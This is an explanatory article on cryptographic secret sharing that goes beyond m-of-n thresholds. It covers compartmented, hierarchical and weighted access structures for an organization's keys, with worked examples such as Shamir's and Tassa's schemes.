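# Access structures beyond m-of-n thresholds: weighted, hierarchical and compartmented control of an organization's keys

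## What is an access structure, and what can a plain threshold not express?

Secret sharing is a family of cryptographic methods for dividing a secret, usually a key, among several people so that only certain combinations of them can recover it. The secret might be the key with which a company signs its payments, or the key to an encrypted file that the company must neither lose nor leak. *Secret-sharing schemes* (Beimel, 2011) describes the standard set-up, in which a dealer splits the secret into pieces of data called shares and distributes them, and only authorized sets of participants can reconstruct the secret from their shares. A holder is a person or device that keeps a share.

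The simplest rule about who may recover a key is a threshold, such as any three of five people. Many organizations want a more specific rule. Suppose a company has two security officers, A and B, and three executives, C, D and E, and its board decides that using the master key requires at least one officer and at least two executives. No threshold can express this officer-and-executives rule.

### Why organizations split keys

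*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with the problem of storing a key safely. A key kept in one well-guarded place is hard to steal, but a single computer failure or sudden death can make it permanently inaccessible. Keeping copies in several places prevents that loss, but a leak of any one copy exposes the whole key. An m-of-n threshold rule reduces both risks by giving each of n holders a share. Any m shares can recover the key, and fewer than m are useless. Under a 3-of-5 rule, if a fire destroys two shares and a spy copies two of the remaining three, the company can still recover its key but the spy cannot.

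A threshold also protects against dishonest insiders. Shamir imagined a company that signs its checks digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key is convenient but easy to abuse, while requiring all of them to take part in every signature is safe but impractical. If three must take part, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, Simmons (1990) argued more generally that when an organization cannot identify anyone it trusts unconditionally, its only remedy is to require several people to concur. His model was the two-man rule for nuclear weapons.

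Physical locks can do this too, but they can require hundreds of locks and keys. Shamir quoted a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open. Two different groups can't share that lock, because together they have at least six members, who must be able to open every lock. Eleven people form 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

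### Shamir's scheme

Shamir replaced the ring of keys with a single number per person. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general m points determine a polynomial of degree m − 1. The dealer picks a random polynomial of that degree whose constant term is the secret, and gives each holder the polynomial's value at a different point. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, which must be larger than both the secret and the number of holders.

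A toy case with 3-of-5 and the prime 17 shows the whole mechanism. Let the secret be 7, and suppose the dealer draws the random coefficients 3 and 5:

q(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

A receives q(1) = 15, B receives q(2) = 16, C receives q(3) = 10, D receives q(4) = 14 and E receives q(5) = 11. When A, C and D meet, they multiply their shares by 2, −2 and 1 and add the results to get 30 − 20 + 14 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. The multipliers come from the standard formula for fitting a polynomial through given points. They depend only on which holders meet, so they need not be secret.

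Now let A and C try it without D. They can work out that the secret equals 10 plus D's share, but D's share could be any of the 17 possible numbers with equal probability, so they know exactly as much as a stranger does. Ribeiro, in *Secret sharing*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the general proof. For any candidate secret, exactly one polynomial of the right degree passes through that candidate and the m − 1 known shares, so those shares are equally likely whatever the secret is. More computing power would not help. (A real system uses an enormously larger prime, or an intruder could simply guess.)

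### Access structures, perfect schemes and ideal schemes

An access structure, or rule, is the full list of sets of holders that may recover or use the secret. Each set on the list is called an authorized set. Five people form 32 sets, counting the empty one, and the officer-and-executives rule authorizes 12 of them.

Listing only the minimal sets is enough to describe all 12 authorized sets. An authorized set is minimal if it stops being authorized when anyone leaves. The example has six minimal sets, each made up of either A or B and two of C, D and E. The other six authorized sets are these with people added. This method depends on the rule being monotone, which means that adding people to an authorized set never makes it unauthorized. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, state the condition formally: if X belongs to the access structure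 and Y is a set of holders that contains X, then Y also belongs to it.

Secret sharing can handle only monotone rules because, as Ribeiro explains, a larger group has all the shares of any smaller group inside it. This excludes some natural rules. For example, a company cannot split a key so that C and D can use it only when B is absent, because B's arrival doesn't remove anything C and D already know. To enforce that rule, the company would need a guard or software that checks who is present.

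Two more words describe how well a scheme carries out its rule. A scheme is perfect if an unauthorized set learns nothing at all about the secret. Cutting a 128-bit key into two halves is a way of splitting it, but an imperfect one, since either half leaves only 64 bits to guess. Tassa, in *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing*, writes the requirement in terms of entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty. For a secret S and a set of holders V,

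H(S | shares of V) = 0 if V is authorized, and H(S | shares of V) = H(S) if it is not.

A perfect scheme is also ideal if every share is as small as the secret. No perfect scheme can give a smaller share to a holder who belongs to some minimal authorized set. If D's share had fewer possible values than the secret, A and C could try each value and rule out every secret that never appeared. They would then learn something about the secret, which a perfect scheme must prevent. Shamir's scheme is ideal. In the toy case, the secret and all five shares are numbers between 0 and 16.

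### Why no threshold fits

The officer-and-executives rule authorizes {A,C,D} but not {A,B,C}, although both sets have three members. A plain threshold depends only on the number of members, so it would authorize both sets or neither.

The toy polynomial shows that a 3-of-5 threshold would let in groups the board did not intend. A, B and C can recover the secret with multipliers 3, −3 and 1, since 45 − 48 + 10 = 7, although only one executive has agreed. C, D and E can also recover it, with no security officer involved. Raising the threshold to four blocks both groups, but it also blocks all six three-person teams that the board meant to allow.

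Separation-of-duty policies, long used in access control, have the same limit as plain thresholds. They require a team of at least k users for a sensitive task. Li and Wang point out in *Beyond Separation of Duty* that such policies specify how many people must take part but not what qualifications they need.

Thresholds are a tiny fraction of the rules an organization might want. With five holders, only five of the 7,579 possible monotone rules are thresholds, leaving aside the two trivial rules (nobody can ever recover the secret, or anyone can without a share). Benaloh and Leichter give a small example in which four trustees form two fixed pairs, and either pair can recover the secret but no mixed pair can. They prove that no threshold produces this rule, even if some trustees receive more shares than others.

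Shamir and George Blakley independently published threshold schemes in 1979. The idea of partial keys had already appeared in print that February, in a Berkeley memorandum by Chaum (1979), *Computer Systems Established, Maintained, and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups*. In 1987 Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed how to share a secret under any monotone rule, though a holder might need a very large number of shares. In a paper at the 1988 CRYPTO conference, Simmons argued that real applications needed considerably more than m-of-n, and described rules for people in separate groups and for people of different rank.

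### Two readings of "one officer plus two executives"

Groups and ranks are easy to confuse, and the board's phrase could mean either.

A compartmented rule divides the holders into groups and requires a minimum number from each. Simmons's example was a treaty under which a controlled action needs the agreement of two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team, however many more Russians agree. If the company's rule is compartmented, it requires one officer and two executives, and a second officer cannot replace a missing executive.

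A hierarchical rule ranks the holders in levels, and a higher-ranked holder can stand in for a lower-ranked one. Tassa's example is a bank transfer that needs signatures from three employees, at least one of them a department manager, so three managers could also sign it. If officers outrank executives, the company's rule becomes "three people, at least one of them an officer", and A and B can act with one executive.

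| Who is present | Number of sets | 3-of-5 | Compartmented reading | Hierarchical reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people or fewer | 16 | no | no | no |
| One officer, two executives | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| Two officers, one executive | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Three executives, no officer | 1 | yes | no | no |
| Four or five people | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Authorized sets** | **of 32** | **16** | **12** | **15** |

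The two readings differ in just three sets, {A,B,C}, {A,B,D} and {A,B,E}, but the choice between them affects both security and availability. Suppose both security officers are corrupt, or one intruder has broken into both their laptops. The attackers must still win over one executive under the hierarchical reading, or two under the compartmented reading. Now suppose two of the five holders are unreachable. The hierarchical reading locks the company out only if the missing pair is A and B. The compartmented reading also locks it out whenever two executives are missing, which makes four of the ten possible pairs.

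The right reading depends on why the executives are there. If they contribute a business judgment that security staff are not supposed to make, an officer cannot replace an executive, and the compartmented reading is right. If the board only wants three trustworthy people and considers officers more trustworthy, the hierarchical reading serves it better and will fail less often. The board's original wording of the officer-and-executives rule is compartmented. Ideal schemes exist for both readings, but they work differently, so the board has to choose before the dealer splits the key.

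### One person in two roles

Both readings assume that each person belongs to only one group. Simmons partitions the participants, and Tassa's definition requires that no two levels share a member. But a person in a company can belong to more than one group, for example if C, an executive, also becomes a security officer.

The strictest policy forbids one person from holding both roles. This ban is usually called *static separation of duty*, and *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) defines its simplest form as a pair of roles that no user may hold together. C would have to give up one post, and the 12 authorized sets would stay the same. A looser policy, *dynamic* separation, lets one person hold both roles but not use both on the same transaction. *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009) gives the example of an employee who may both initiate and authorize payments, but may not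 authorize a payment that he or she initiated. Applied to the key, this policy lets C count as either an officer or an executive each time the key is used. This adds one authorized set, {C,D,E}, with C as the officer, for a total of 13.

If the rule doesn't cover this, C may count as both an officer and an executive. Then C and D are enough, as are C and E, because each pair supplies one officer and two executives. The number of authorized sets rises to 15, and two people can do what the board intended to require three people to do.

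The hierarchical reading fails for a different reason. It always requires three people, but when A, B and C are all officers, any three of the five include at least one officer, so the rule is equivalent to plain 3-of-5.

A written rule therefore has to state whether anyone may hold both roles, whether such a person counts once or twice, and the smallest number of different people who may act. If shares enforce the rule, a dealer who gives C an officer's share on top of an executive's share counts C twice, whatever the written policy, because the calculation uses only the shares and not the identities of their holders. *Role-Based Access Controls* notes the equivalent problem in ordinary software, where a system can check static separation from the list of roles alone but also needs the acting user's identity to check dynamic separation. To get the 13-set version from shares alone, the dealer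 has to split the key for those 13 sets of named people rather than by job title.

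## How can some key holders count for more than others?

A dealer can make a key holder count twice by giving that holder two shares. The result is a weighted rule, in which each holder has a number, called a weight, and a set of holders is authorized when its weights add up to at least a fixed quota. Beimel, Tassa and Weinreb's *Characterizing Ideal Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing* gives the example of shareholders who own different amounts of a company's stock. It also notes that every rule with fractional weights has an equivalent with whole-number weights.

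The hierarchical reading of the board's phrase, "three people, at least one of them an officer", can be written as a weighted rule in which each officer has a weight of 3, each executive has a weight of 2, and the quota is 7. One officer and two executives reach 7, and two officers and one executive reach 8. The three executives together fall short with 6, and so do the two officers.

### Several shares for one person

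Shamir's 1979 paper included the simplest weighted scheme, in which a holder of weight w receives w ordinary shares. For the rule above, the dealer sets a 7-of-12 threshold and gives three shares to each officer and two to each executive. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) still uses this method to create levels of authority among signers, giving more shares to the more important ones.

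The drawback is that a holder of weight w stores w shares, each as large as the key. For a 256-bit key, an officer of weight three stores only 96 bytes, but weights that represent money can be very large. In *Swiper*, Tonkikh and Freitas (2023) collected the weights of 104 participants in the Aptos blockchain, which total about 847 million. Storing that many shares at 32 bytes each would take 27 gigabytes. If the quota were half the total weight, recovering the key would mean fitting a polynomial through more than 420 million points.

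Sometimes much smaller weights give exactly the same rule, because a holder's weight says surprisingly little about that holder's power.

### Weight is not power

Suppose three holders have weights 49, 49 and 2, and the quota is 51. Any two of them together reach the quota and none reaches it alone, so this is a 2-of-3 rule. The holder with weight 2 has as much power as each of the others, and the dealer can hand out three shares instead of 100.

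The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures a holder's power as the fraction of all possible sets of the other holders that are unauthorized without this holder but authorized with them. With n holders, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sets of the others. In the 49–49–2 case, each holder is decisive when exactly one of the other two is present, which is two sets out of four, so all three have an index of 1/2. If the weights are 50, 49 and 1, with the same quota, the indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

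A holder with a large weight can even have no power. With weights 26, 26, 26 and 22 and a quota of 52, the fourth holder never makes a difference, and *A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes* (Hameed and Slinko, 2013) calls such a holder a dummy. A larger weight can also give a holder disproportionately more power. The paper describes the United Nations Security Council as a weighted rule with 7 for each of the five permanent members, 1 for each of the ten others, and a quota of 39. A permanent member is decisive in 848 of the 16,384 possible sets of other members and a non-permanent member in 84, so a permanent member has about ten times the power with seven times the weight.

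Under the compartmented reading, the index gives each of the company's executives more power than each officer. Of the 16 possible sets of the other four holders, an officer is decisive in 4 and an executive in 6. This is because either officer can replace the other, while two of the three executives always have to agree. The board may not expect this result, since requiring "one security officer" sounds like a privilege for officers. Under the hierarchical reading the order is reversed, with an officer decisive in 7 sets and an executive in 5. The index treats every set as equally likely, which real absences and attacks are not, so it can help check what a rule means but does not estimate risk.

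### Why no weights produce the officer-and-executives rule

The board's original, compartmented rule is not a weighted rule. To prove this, suppose that some weights did produce it. The rule treats A and B alike, so the weights would still work if A and B exchanged theirs, and they would also work if both officers had the average of the two. The same is true of C, D and E. So if any weights work, there must be some that give both officers the same weight a and all three executives the same weight b. With q as the quota:

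- a + 2b ≥ q, because {A,C,D} is authorized
- 2a + b < q, because {A,B,C} is not
- 3b < q, because {C,D,E} is not

The first two lines give a + 2b > 2a + b, so b is larger than a. The first and third give a + 2b > 3b, so a is larger than b, which is a contradiction.

Weights can keep out either kind of unwanted team, but not both. Giving officers 3 and executives 2, with a quota of 7, keeps out the three executives but lets in two officers with one executive. Giving officers 2 and executives 3, with a quota of 8, keeps out two officers with one executive, and the only unwanted team it lets in is the three executives, {C,D,E}. The second scheme authorizes the same 13 sets that the company would want if C held both jobs but could use only one at a time.

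Whether a rule is weighted can also be tested without algebra. Suppose B and D change places between two authorized teams, {A,C,D} and {B,C,E}. The new teams are {A,B,C} and {C,D,E}, and both are unauthorized. The two teams together still have the same members, with C counted twice, so their total weight has not changed. Under a weighted rule, that total would have to be at least 2q before the swap and less than 2q after it, which is impossible. Hameed and Slinko cite a 1960 theorem that a monotone rule is weighted exactly when no such exchange, among any number of authorized sets, makes all of them unauthorized.

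When swapping just two people is enough, as it is here, the holders cannot even be ranked by importance. If C and D are already present, A is more useful than E. If A and C are present, D is more useful than B.

The difficulty disappears if the company has only one officer. With e executives, the officer can have a weight of e − 1 and each executive a weight of 1, with the quota set at e + 1. The officer and two executives reach the quota, but the officer and one executive have only e, and so do all the executives together. However, the key is lost if the officer's shares are lost, which is a good reason to have two officers.

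### When one number per holder is enough

In the one-officer rule with ten executives, the officer would hold nine Shamir shares. The dealer can instead give the officer a random number r and split the secret minus r among the executives under a 2-of-10 threshold. Everyone then stores a single number, so the scheme is ideal.

Beimel, Tassa and Weinreb worked out exactly which weighted rules allow this. A weighted rule has an ideal scheme if and only if it takes one of three forms:

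- a hierarchy of at most three levels, in which a set qualifies if, for some level, it has enough members from that level and above
- one of two kinds of "tripartite" rule, which divides the holders into three classes and sets conditions on how many come from each
- a composition of two smaller ideal weighted rules, in which a group of holders jointly fills one seat in another rule

The weights are a poor guide to how much each holder must store. Suppose nine holders have weights 16, 16, 17, 18, 19, 24, 24, 24 and 24, and the quota is 92. Melissaris and Wood explain in *Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing* that a set qualifies if it has all four of the heaviest holders, or if it has at least five members, including at least two of the five heaviest. This rule is tripartite, so each holder needs only one number instead of as many as 24. By contrast, the weights 1, 1, 1 and 2 with a quota of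 3 have no ideal scheme.

In one example of composition, five holders have weight 1, three have weight 3, and the quota is 6. The dealer splits the secret under a 2-of-4 rule, gives three of the shares to the heavy holders, and splits the fourth among the light holders under a 3-of-5 rule. Many compositions of this kind are not weighted, and Hameed and Slinko later determined which ones are. The officer-and-executives rule, for example, is not weighted even though all its parts are thresholds. It is a 2-of-2 rule in which either officer can supply one share and any two executives can supply the other.

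For weighted rules outside these three families, shares have to be larger than the secret, and the weights may be huge. Farràs and Guiot report in *Revisiting Beimel-Weinreb Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing Schemes* that some rules for n holders need weights that grow roughly as 2 to the power n log n. Beimel and Weinreb (2005), in *Monotone circuits for weighted threshold functions*, proved that shares need not grow that fast. They expressed every weighted rule as a circuit of AND and OR gates and used known methods to turn the circuit into shares. Whatever the weights, their perfect scheme has shares at most n^O(log n) times the size of the secret. If the scheme only has to withstand attackers with limited computing power, share size is polynomial in n.

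The perfect version matters mostly in theory. For 100 holders, n^(log n) is already about 10¹³, so the plain Shamir method is more efficient for any realistic weights. The other version was originally impractical because it relied on sorting networks. Farràs and Guiot replaced these with simpler threshold gates. With this change, each holder keeps a short share, and most of the data is public.

### Cheaper schemes that leave a gap

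Another way to save space is to use a ramp scheme, which replaces the single quota with two weight limits. Sets above the higher limit can recover the secret, and sets below the lower limit learn nothing. Sets in between may learn part of the secret or all of it.

*Cryptography with Weights* (Garg, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses remainders instead of polynomials. Suppose the secret is 3, and everyone knows it lies between 0 and 4. The dealer adds a random multiple of 5, say 85, to get 88. One holder receives the remainder after division by 11, which is 0, and another the remainder after division by 13, which is 10. Only one number below 143 (11 × 13) has both remainders, so together they can find 88, and the remainder after dividing it by 5 is the secret, 3. In the weighted version, the dealer gives a holder of weight w a divisor about w bits long. When holders combine their remainders,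 their divisors multiply, so the bit lengths, and therefore the weights, add up.

A share then takes about w bits, where Shamir's method would need 128w for a 128-bit key. But this saving requires a large enough gap, which *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (Shehata, Han and Thyagarajan, 2025) puts at a little over twice the security level, or about 256 units of weight for 128-bit security. If the gap is smaller, the dealer has to multiply all the weights until the gap is large enough. In the company's 3-and-2 rule the gap is a single unit, between 6 and 7, so an officer's share would grow to more than 768 bits, more than twice the size of three Shamir shares. The original scheme also assumes an honest dealer. Shehata and colleagues added proofs that let holders check the shares they received. For a system like Ethereum, these proofs are under 2 kilobytes long.

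*Weighted Secret Sharing from Wiretap Channels* (Benhamouda, Halevi and Stambler, 2023) offers two schemes. The first rounds the weights before handing out shares. For the 104 Aptos participants and a gap between one third and one half of the total weight, no holder would need more than about 6,300 numbers. In the second, the dealer encodes the secret, adds random noise and publishes the result, then gives each holder part of the noise, with more for heavier holders. Holders who meet subtract their parts. An error-correcting code removes the remaining noise if there is little of it, but the secret stays hidden if there is a lot. The size of a share depends only on the gap and the security level, but it can be large. By the paper's rough estimate, a gap of one sixth means about 500 million bits, or 60 megabytes, per holder.

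Tonkikh and Freitas's program, Swiper, replaces large weights with small whole numbers called tickets, so that any set of holders with less than one third of the weight gets less than half of the tickets. It never needs more than about 1.33 tickets per holder on average. For Aptos it needed 27 tickets in all, so at least 77 of the 104 participants received none. An extra round of messages can restore an exact quota if honest holders release their part only after enough weight has voted in favor. The quota then depends on the honest holders' software, and corrupt holders with enough tickets could skip the vote.

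| Scheme | Share of a holder with weight w | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| w Shamir shares | w times the key | nothing |
| Garg and colleagues | about w bits, if the gap is large enough | sharp quota, perfect secrecy, recovery by a simple weighted sum |
| Benhamouda and colleagues, rounding | at most n(1 + 10/gap) numbers | sharp quota |
| Benhamouda and colleagues, noise | depends on the gap, not on w | sharp quota, perfect secrecy, absolute certainty of recovery |
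| Tonkikh and Freitas | 1.33 shares or fewer on average | sharp quota, and any share at all for many light holders |

Losing perfect secrecy matters little, since the chance of a leak is negligible. Losing the sharp quota matters more, and how much depends on what the quota is for. Blockchain designers can often accept a gap because they assume that less than a third of the weight is dishonest and that more than half will take part, but a board that has decided exactly which teams may use a key cannot accept one. Farràs and Guiot, in *Reducing the Share Size of Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing Schemes*, warn that when weights are nearly equal and the quota is near half the total, even a small gap can affect almost every set.

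One proposal is to replace the rule with a similar one that has small weights and a sharp quota. The method finds this replacement using Chow parameters, which for monotone rules measure the same influence as the Banzhaf index. Secrecy remains perfect, and only a tiny fraction of the sets of key holders switch between authorized and unauthorized. Even that may be too many for a master key, because a single wrongly authorized team could steal it.

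Another option is to keep the quota sharp and assume that attackers have limited computing power. *Weighted Cryptography with Weight-Independent Complexity* (Goel, Sasmal and Wang, 2026) does this for encryption and signatures. The complexity of its schemes does not depend on the weights, but a trusted party must set up the system.

### Groups that keep growing

The schemes so far assume that the dealer knows all the holders and their weights from the start. In *evolving* secret sharing, new holders keep arriving, the dealer doesn't know how many there will be, and nobody may change the shares already handed out. The quota can change with each arrival. This matters for weighted rules because a fixed quota of 7 would fall from more than half of the total weight to a third if new holders raised the total from 12 to 21.

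*Taming Adaptive Security and New Access Structures in Evolving Secret Sharing* (Francati, Giammusso and Venturi, 2026) presents schemes for weighted rules of this kind that withstand an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt as the attack proceeds. In earlier schemes, shares grew in proportion to the total weight so far. *Beyond the Linear Barrier* (2026), by the same researchers, reduces this growth to a power of the logarithm of the total weight, so doubling everyone's weight barely changes the size of a share.

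The main scheme rests on strong assumptions. It requires weights that never change, and it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but hides how it works. This takes an extremely large amount of computation. A variant allows the weights of existing holders to change, but it protects only against an attacker who picks all the victims in advance. A company with five holders doesn't need either scheme, since it can split the key again when someone joins.

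## How can rank be built into the shares?

Shamir's weighted method builds rank into a key by giving senior people more shares. Simmons objected that the most senior people then have to guard the most secret data. He wanted shares of equal size, each with a value that depends on how it combines with the others.

### Two kinds of hierarchical rule

Two kinds of hierarchical rule assign a minimum to each level of holders. Everyone at that level or above counts toward its minimum, and the minimums rise from the top level down.

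A *conjunctive* rule requires a team to meet every minimum. Tassa's bank transfer is one example, and the company's hierarchical reading, "three people, at least one of them an officer", is another.

A *disjunctive* rule requires a team to meet only one of the minimums. Simmons described a vault that any two vice presidents or any three senior tellers can open. The bank could set up a separate threshold scheme for each group, but then one vice president and two tellers could not open the vault, because their shares would belong to different schemes. Simmons thought a bank would probably find that unacceptable. Under a disjunctive rule, the vice president counts as a third teller, so the three can open the vault.

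For the company, a disjunctive rule might be "two officers, or any three people". This lets C, D and E act without an officer, so a board that wants an officer's consent every time needs the conjunctive rule.

Under the conjunctive rule, holders who refuse to take part can block the use of the key if they include both officers or any three people. The disjunctive rule authorizes exactly these groups, so mathematicians call the two rules duals. Tassa points out that every conjunctive rule has a disjunctive dual and that, by an earlier theorem, an ideal scheme exists for one whenever it exists for the other.

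Simmons's own scheme for disjunctive rules was geometric. For "two officers, or any three people", the dealer draws a secret line inside a secret plane in three-dimensional space. The secret line and plane cross a public line at the same point, which gives the secret. Officers receive points on the secret line, and executives receive other points on the plane. Two officers can draw the line, and any three people can reconstruct the plane. The scheme isn't ideal, because each share is a point in space, which takes three numbers. The dealer also has to check that no points line up by accident, and the number of checks can grow exponentially.

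Brickell (1990), in *Some Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes*, reduced every share to the size of the secret. But one of his two methods for disjunctive rules still needed the checks, and the other required the dealer to find a special algebraic number. Tassa later found a simpler method that works for both disjunctive and conjunctive rules.

### Tassa's scheme for "three people, at least one an officer"

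As in Shamir's scheme, the dealer hides the secret as the constant term of a random polynomial. Officers receive values of the polynomial, while executives receive values of its derivative, which is the polynomial's slope at each point.

Let the secret be 42 and the prime 101, and suppose the dealer draws the coefficients 7 and 3:

P(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x² (mod 101)

P′(x) = 7 + 6x (mod 101)

| Holder | Identity (x) | Share |
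|---|---|---|
| A, officer | 1 | P(1) = 52 |
| B, officer | 2 | P(2) = 68 |
| C, executive | 3 | P′(3) = 25 |
| D, executive | 4 | P′(4) = 31 |
| E, executive | 5 | P′(5) = 37 |

The identities are public, but the shares are secret. Holders also know the form of the polynomial, S + ax + bx², but not the numbers S, a and b.

When A, C and D meet, the executives start with the derivative, a + 2bx. Between x = 3 and x = 4 it rises from 25 to 31, so 2b = 6 and b = 3. Then a = 25 − 18 = 7. A's share is S + a + b = 52, so S = 42.

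A, B and C can also recover the secret. The difference between the officers' shares gives a + 3b = 16, and C's share gives a + 6b = 25. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3b = 9, so b = 3 and a = 7. A's share again gives S = 42.

C, D and E also have three shares, but all three come from the derivative, which doesn't include the polynomial's constant term. They can work out that a is 7 and b is 3, but every possible secret from 0 to 100 fits their shares equally well. Adding a fourth or fifth executive would not help.

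The same idea extends to more levels. Suppose a rule requires seven people, including at least four from the top two levels and at least two from the top level. The dealer uses a polynomial of degree 6, which has seven unknown coefficients. The top level gets values of the polynomial, the middle level gets values of its second derivative, and the bottom level gets values of its fourth derivative. Each derivative removes one more coefficient, so the bottom level's shares contain no information about the first four. That information has to come from at least four people in the top two levels. The scheme is ideal because each person holds a single number, however many levels there are.

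### When the shares do not fit together

Finding a polynomial from a mixture of values and derivatives is called *Birkhoff interpolation*. Shamir's scheme uses values alone, and the right number of them always determines exactly one polynomial. With Birkhoff interpolation, the right number of shares may leave several possible polynomials.

Pólya's condition is easy to check and necessary for a unique answer. It requires the data to include at least one value of the polynomial itself, at least two items that are either values or first derivatives, at least three that go no further than second derivatives, and so on. Tassa proves that the authorized sets in his scheme always meet this condition and the unauthorized ones never do. However, meeting it does not guarantee a unique answer.

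For two officers with identities x₁ and x₂ and an executive with identity x₃, the equations have a unique solution only if this determinant is not zero:

(x₂ − x₁)(2x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

The first factor is never zero, because the officers have different identities. The second is zero when the executive's identity is exactly halfway between theirs. Suppose the officers had identities 1 and 3 and the executive had identity 2. With the same polynomial, the officers' shares would be 52 and 90, and the executive's would be 19. A parabola's slope halfway between two points always equals its average slope between them, so the officers can already calculate the executive's share as (90 − 52)/2 = 19. The share gives them no new information, so the three cannot recover the key even though they are an authorized team.

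Badly chosen identities can also let two people recover a key that should require three. Suppose an officer has identity 4 and an executive has identity 2. Their shares are P(4) = 17 and P′(2) = 19. The officer's share is S + 4a + 16b, and four times the executive's share is 4a + 16b. Subtracting gives S = 17 − 76 = −59, which is 42 modulo 101.

Both failures occur because the secret is P(0), the share an officer with identity 0 would receive. In the second case, the executive's identity is halfway between 0 and 4, so the slope determines the difference between the real officer's share and the secret. Tassa therefore adds an imaginary officer with identity 0 when testing a set of identities. If every smallest authorized team, including those with the imaginary officer, has a nonzero determinant, all the real authorized teams can recover the secret and unauthorized sets learn nothing.

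### Two ways to choose identities

Tassa's first remedy is to number the holders in order of rank, giving every officer a lower number than every executive. An executive's number can then never be halfway between two officers' numbers, or between an officer's number and 0. For ordinary numbers, a 1969 theorem by Atkinson and Sharma guarantees that this ordering works for any number of levels.

Arithmetic modulo a prime needs an extra condition, because a nonzero number can equal zero modulo the prime. With officers at 1 and 2 and an executive at 4, the second factor of the determinant is 8 − 3 = 5, which is nonzero in ordinary arithmetic but zero modulo 5. If N is the largest identity, the factor lies between 0 and 2N, so any prime larger than 2N is safe for three-person teams. The company's largest identity is 5, so any prime above 10 works, including 101.

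For teams of k people, Tassa proves that ordered identities work if the prime q satisfies

q > 2^(2−k) · (k−1)^((k−1)/2) · (k−1)! · N^((k−1)(k−2)/2)

This limit tightens quickly as the team grows. With a 128-bit prime, the largest identity can be over 1.2 million for a team of five, but only 3,637 for a team of six, 200 for seven and 38 for eight. A company can leave gaps between the levels' identities to make room for new people, but the gaps use up some of this range.

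The second remedy is to choose identities at random from the nonzero numbers modulo q. With n holders and teams of k, the probability that any authorized team fails or any unauthorized set learns something is at most

C(n+1, k) · (k−1)(k−2) / (2(q−k))

where C(n+1, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from the holders and the imaginary officer. For the company this comes to 20/(q − 3). With the toy prime of 101 the limit is about 20%, which is far too high, but with a 128-bit prime it is less than 1 in 10³⁷. The dealer can also test each new identity against those already assigned and replace it if it causes a failure. Tassa considers this feasible for up to about 30 holders.

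Ordered identities are the better choice for the company because they carry no risk and need no testing. Random identities suit organizations whose teams are too large for the ordered method.

The company could also avoid Birkhoff interpolation by using a simpler method that Tassa describes and credits to A. Wool. The dealer writes the secret as the sum of two random-looking numbers, gives the first to both officers and splits the second among all five people under a 3-of-5 threshold. Recovering both numbers takes three people, including an officer. Each officer stores two numbers, which take up 64 bytes for a 256-bit key, compared with 32 bytes in Tassa's own scheme. With only two levels, the main advantage of Tassa's scheme is therefore mathematical elegance. The saving grows with the number of levels, because Wool's method gives the most senior people one number for each level.

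### Letting enough juniors replace the seniors

To turn his scheme into a disjunctive one, Tassa makes the secret the coefficient of the polynomial's highest power and gives the derivatives to the senior people instead.

For "two officers, or any three people", let the secret again be 42:

P(x) = 10 + 7x + 42x² (mod 101)

Officers A and B receive P′(1) = 91 and P′(2) = 74. Executives C, D and E receive P(3) = 5, P(4) = 3 and P(5) = 85.

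The two officers need only the difference between their shares, 74 − 91 = −17, which is 84 modulo 101 and equals twice the secret. The three executives get the same number from 5 − 2 × 3 + 85 = 84. In a mixed team of A, C and D, subtracting C's share from D's gives a + 7S = −2, where S is the secret and a is the unknown coefficient of x. A's share gives a + 2S = 91. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 5S = −93, which is 8 modulo 101, so S is 42.

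Here a derivative is an advantage because it removes the constant term. That leaves only two unknowns, so two officers are enough. An executive's share still contains the constant term, so three executives are needed if no officer takes part. The dealer must choose identities as carefully as before, and both of Tassa's remedies still work.

In *Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation*, Tassa and Dyn (2006) obtained conjunctive rules using polynomials in two variables instead of derivatives.

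### Which hierarchical rules have ideal schemes?

*Ideal Hierarchical Secret Sharing Schemes*, by Farràs and Padró, uses a definition of "hierarchical" that covers more than conjunctive and disjunctive rules. Holder X is superior to holder Y if every authorized set that contains Y but not X stays authorized when X replaces Y. A rule is hierarchical if, for any two holders, at least one is superior to the other. The definition includes every weighted rule, since a heavier holder can always replace a lighter one. It excludes the original officer-and-executives rule, because A cannot replace D in {B,C,D}, and D cannot replace A in {A,C,E}.

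Some hierarchical rules combine features of both kinds. Suppose the board accepts either two officers or one officer with two executives. This rule always requires an officer, like the conjunctive rule, but lets two officers act alone, like the disjunctive one. The dealer can split the key under a 2-of-3 threshold, give one share to each of two officers and split the third among three executives under another 2-of-3 threshold. *Hierachical Threshold Secret Sharing*, an undated developers' note, uses "hierarchical" for this kind of nesting, in which one share of a threshold scheme is itself split. A company that buys a "hierarchical" product should therefore check which rule it enforces.

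Farràs and Padró worked out exactly which hierarchical rules have ideal schemes. Their test uses the authorized teams that would lose authorization if any member left or were replaced by someone of lower rank. Under the conjunctive company rule, {A,C,D} is such a team, but {A,B,C} is not, since D could replace B.

The test describes each of these teams by how many people it has from each level. If every level has people to spare, the rule has an ideal scheme exactly when two conditions hold:

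- No two different descriptions have the same lowest level.
- If one description reaches further down the hierarchy than another, the two have the same numbers at every level above the other's lowest one.

A longer version of the test handles levels with few people. Every conjunctive rule passes because it has only one description, which for the company is one officer and two executives. Disjunctive rules and the board's mixed rule also pass.

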